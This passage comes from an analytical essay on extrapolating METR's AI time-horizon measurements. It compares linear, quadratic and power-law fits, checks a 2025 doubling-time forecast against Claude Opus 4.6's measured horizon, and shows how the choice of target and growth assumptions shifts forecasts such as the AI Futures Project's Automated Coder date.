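The shape of the trend adds uncertainty that no interval around a straight line includes. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss calculated when each of the four fitted shapes would reach two targets at 50% success. The saturating shape almost never reaches either one. The dates for the other three are averages, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

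| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

For the one-month target, the average dates differ by ten months, which is less than the width of any one interval. For the 125-year target, they differ by two and a half years. The linear and quadratic intervals still overlap, but together they run from July 2028 to October 2033.

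Moss's month seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not 167 working hours. The data end in December 2025, 33 months before September 2028. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would grow about 200-fold over those 33 months. If the target were 167 hours, the trend would be at only 50 minutes in December 2025, although Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of more than five hours. If the target were 730 hours, the trend would be at about 3.5 hours, which is plausible for a line that also passes through weaker AI models.

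A 167-hour target would make the linear date nine months earlier, about December 2027. That is still six months after the June 2027 date calculated from Opus 4.6 with nearly the same doubling time. Moss's data end before Opus 4.6, whose high horizon raises the starting point.

Halving the starting level delays arrival by one doubling time only if the trend is linear. Using Moss's marginal 80% horizon delays the one-month date by 20 months on the linear trend, but by only 14 on the power law and 11 on the quadratic, because the extra doublings on an accelerating trend come when growth is fastest.

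Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats human times as exact. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty within each shape. A forecaster who gave all four shapes equal weight would see about a one-in-four chance that the target is never reached. The average arrival date would then be undefined, so the forecaster would have to use a median. Since the four shapes fit the data about equally well, the weights depend mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

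### How the 2025 forecast has done

Opus 4.6 is an early check on the original trend line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025. Starting from there, a doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the 95% interval for the doubling time gives a range of 2.7 to 4.2 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the predicted range.

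The measured horizon is 1.9 doublings above the prediction, more than four times the typical scatter in the six-model example, so ordinary scatter is unlikely to explain the gap. On the old trend line, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, 13 months later than it did.

Changes in the measurement explain at most part of the miss. Even if the new suite had lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model from 2025, its TH1 horizon would still be 7.7 hours. The miss also didn't depend on Opus 4.6 alone. According to the METR note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, whereas a 207-day doubling time implies a factor of 2.5.

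The faster trends in the same paper were more accurate. The 143-day doubling time for 2024 models predicts 5.4 hours for February 2026, and the three-month doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues had considered too unstable to extrapolate, predicts about 14 hours. The success of the three-month estimate doesn't make it the best guide to the next two years, because a forecaster who picks it now has already seen the result.

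The check shows that the published range was too narrow. All three dates for a one-month horizon in the first table fall before mid-2028, the early end of the 2025 range. Even the date based on a 196-day doubling time does, though its slope is almost the same as in the original forecast. The dates moved mainly because the starting point rose much faster than the original trend line.

### Which horizon is the target?

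All these dates also depend on what a forecaster wants to predict. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees often finish onboarding and begin to produce economic value around then. An AI model with this horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a new employee does. They also followed the researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI able to outperform knowledgeable people who have a month for a task could write large software applications and found startups. But their own forecast covers only software and research tasks.

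Other forecasts concern events that require much longer horizons. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

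Cutting the target to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. That is nearly as much as the seven-month range that METR's 95% interval for the doubling time gives for a one-month horizon. Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time matters even more, since it saves a month and a half on each of the 11 or so doublings that remain. On a straight line, this comes to about 16 months. (The AI Futures model doesn't assume a straight line, so these two effects don't add up to the change in his median.)

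Larger differences between targets easily outweigh the statistical uncertainty. The next table applies the arrival formula to three more distant targets, counting a year as 2,000 hours. The 80% targets start from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes and assume that it doubles as fast as the 50% horizon:

| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 80% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |
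| Three years at 80% success | 12.3 | February 2029 | July 2030 | September 2032 |
| 125 years at 50% success | 14.3 | August 2029 | March 2031 | October 2033 |

With a 131-day doubling time, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in June 2027 and a three-year horizon at 80% arrives in July 2030. These dates are three years apart even though they use the same data and slope. Raising the required success rate for a one-year horizon from 50% to 80% delays its arrival by 14 months. That delay may be somewhat overstated, because METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is probably too short.

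Differences in slope also explain little of the gap between the two main AI Futures forecasters. Eli Lifland uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, close to Kokotajlo's 4, but his median for the Automated Coder is mid-2030, two years later than Kokotajlo's. The half-month difference in doubling time accounts for less than six months of that gap. The AI Futures blog attributes part of the rest to different intuitions about where progress in coding agents is heading. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only has to automate tasks that are long enough for it to reach "escape velocity", after which its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it needs to do.

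### How each doubling compares with the last

When the target is distant, small changes in the growth rate also move the forecast a lot. In the METR note's example, changing one parameter of the AI Futures model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose each doubling takes g times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

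T × (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

instead of T × n. Starting from Opus 4.6, with 131 days for the first doubling, three values of g give these dates:

| Each doubling takes | One month at 50% success | One year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (g = 0.9) | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| The same time (g = 1) | June 2027 | December 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last (g = 1.1) | August 2027 | June 2032 |

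The choice of g moves the date by about four months for the one-month target and by almost four years for the one-year target. When g is 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The METR note says there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything human experts can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. But it also says there is little data on how strong this effect will be.

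### Which tasks does the target include?

Two forecasts with the same one-month target can still cover different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI models will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. It predicts 90% horizons of hours or days on the same tasks. If the 50% forecast is right, AI will reach a one-month horizon on these tasks before any of the dates calculated here for METR's mix of tasks.

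METR's tasks can't determine what a target horizon means for projects that last months, because people usually do such projects together and every task in the suite is self-contained. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR concludes that this question has no right answer because the suite contains no tasks with repeated human feedback. A forecaster who wants a date for either ability therefore has to decide how that ability relates to the measured horizon before using the formula.
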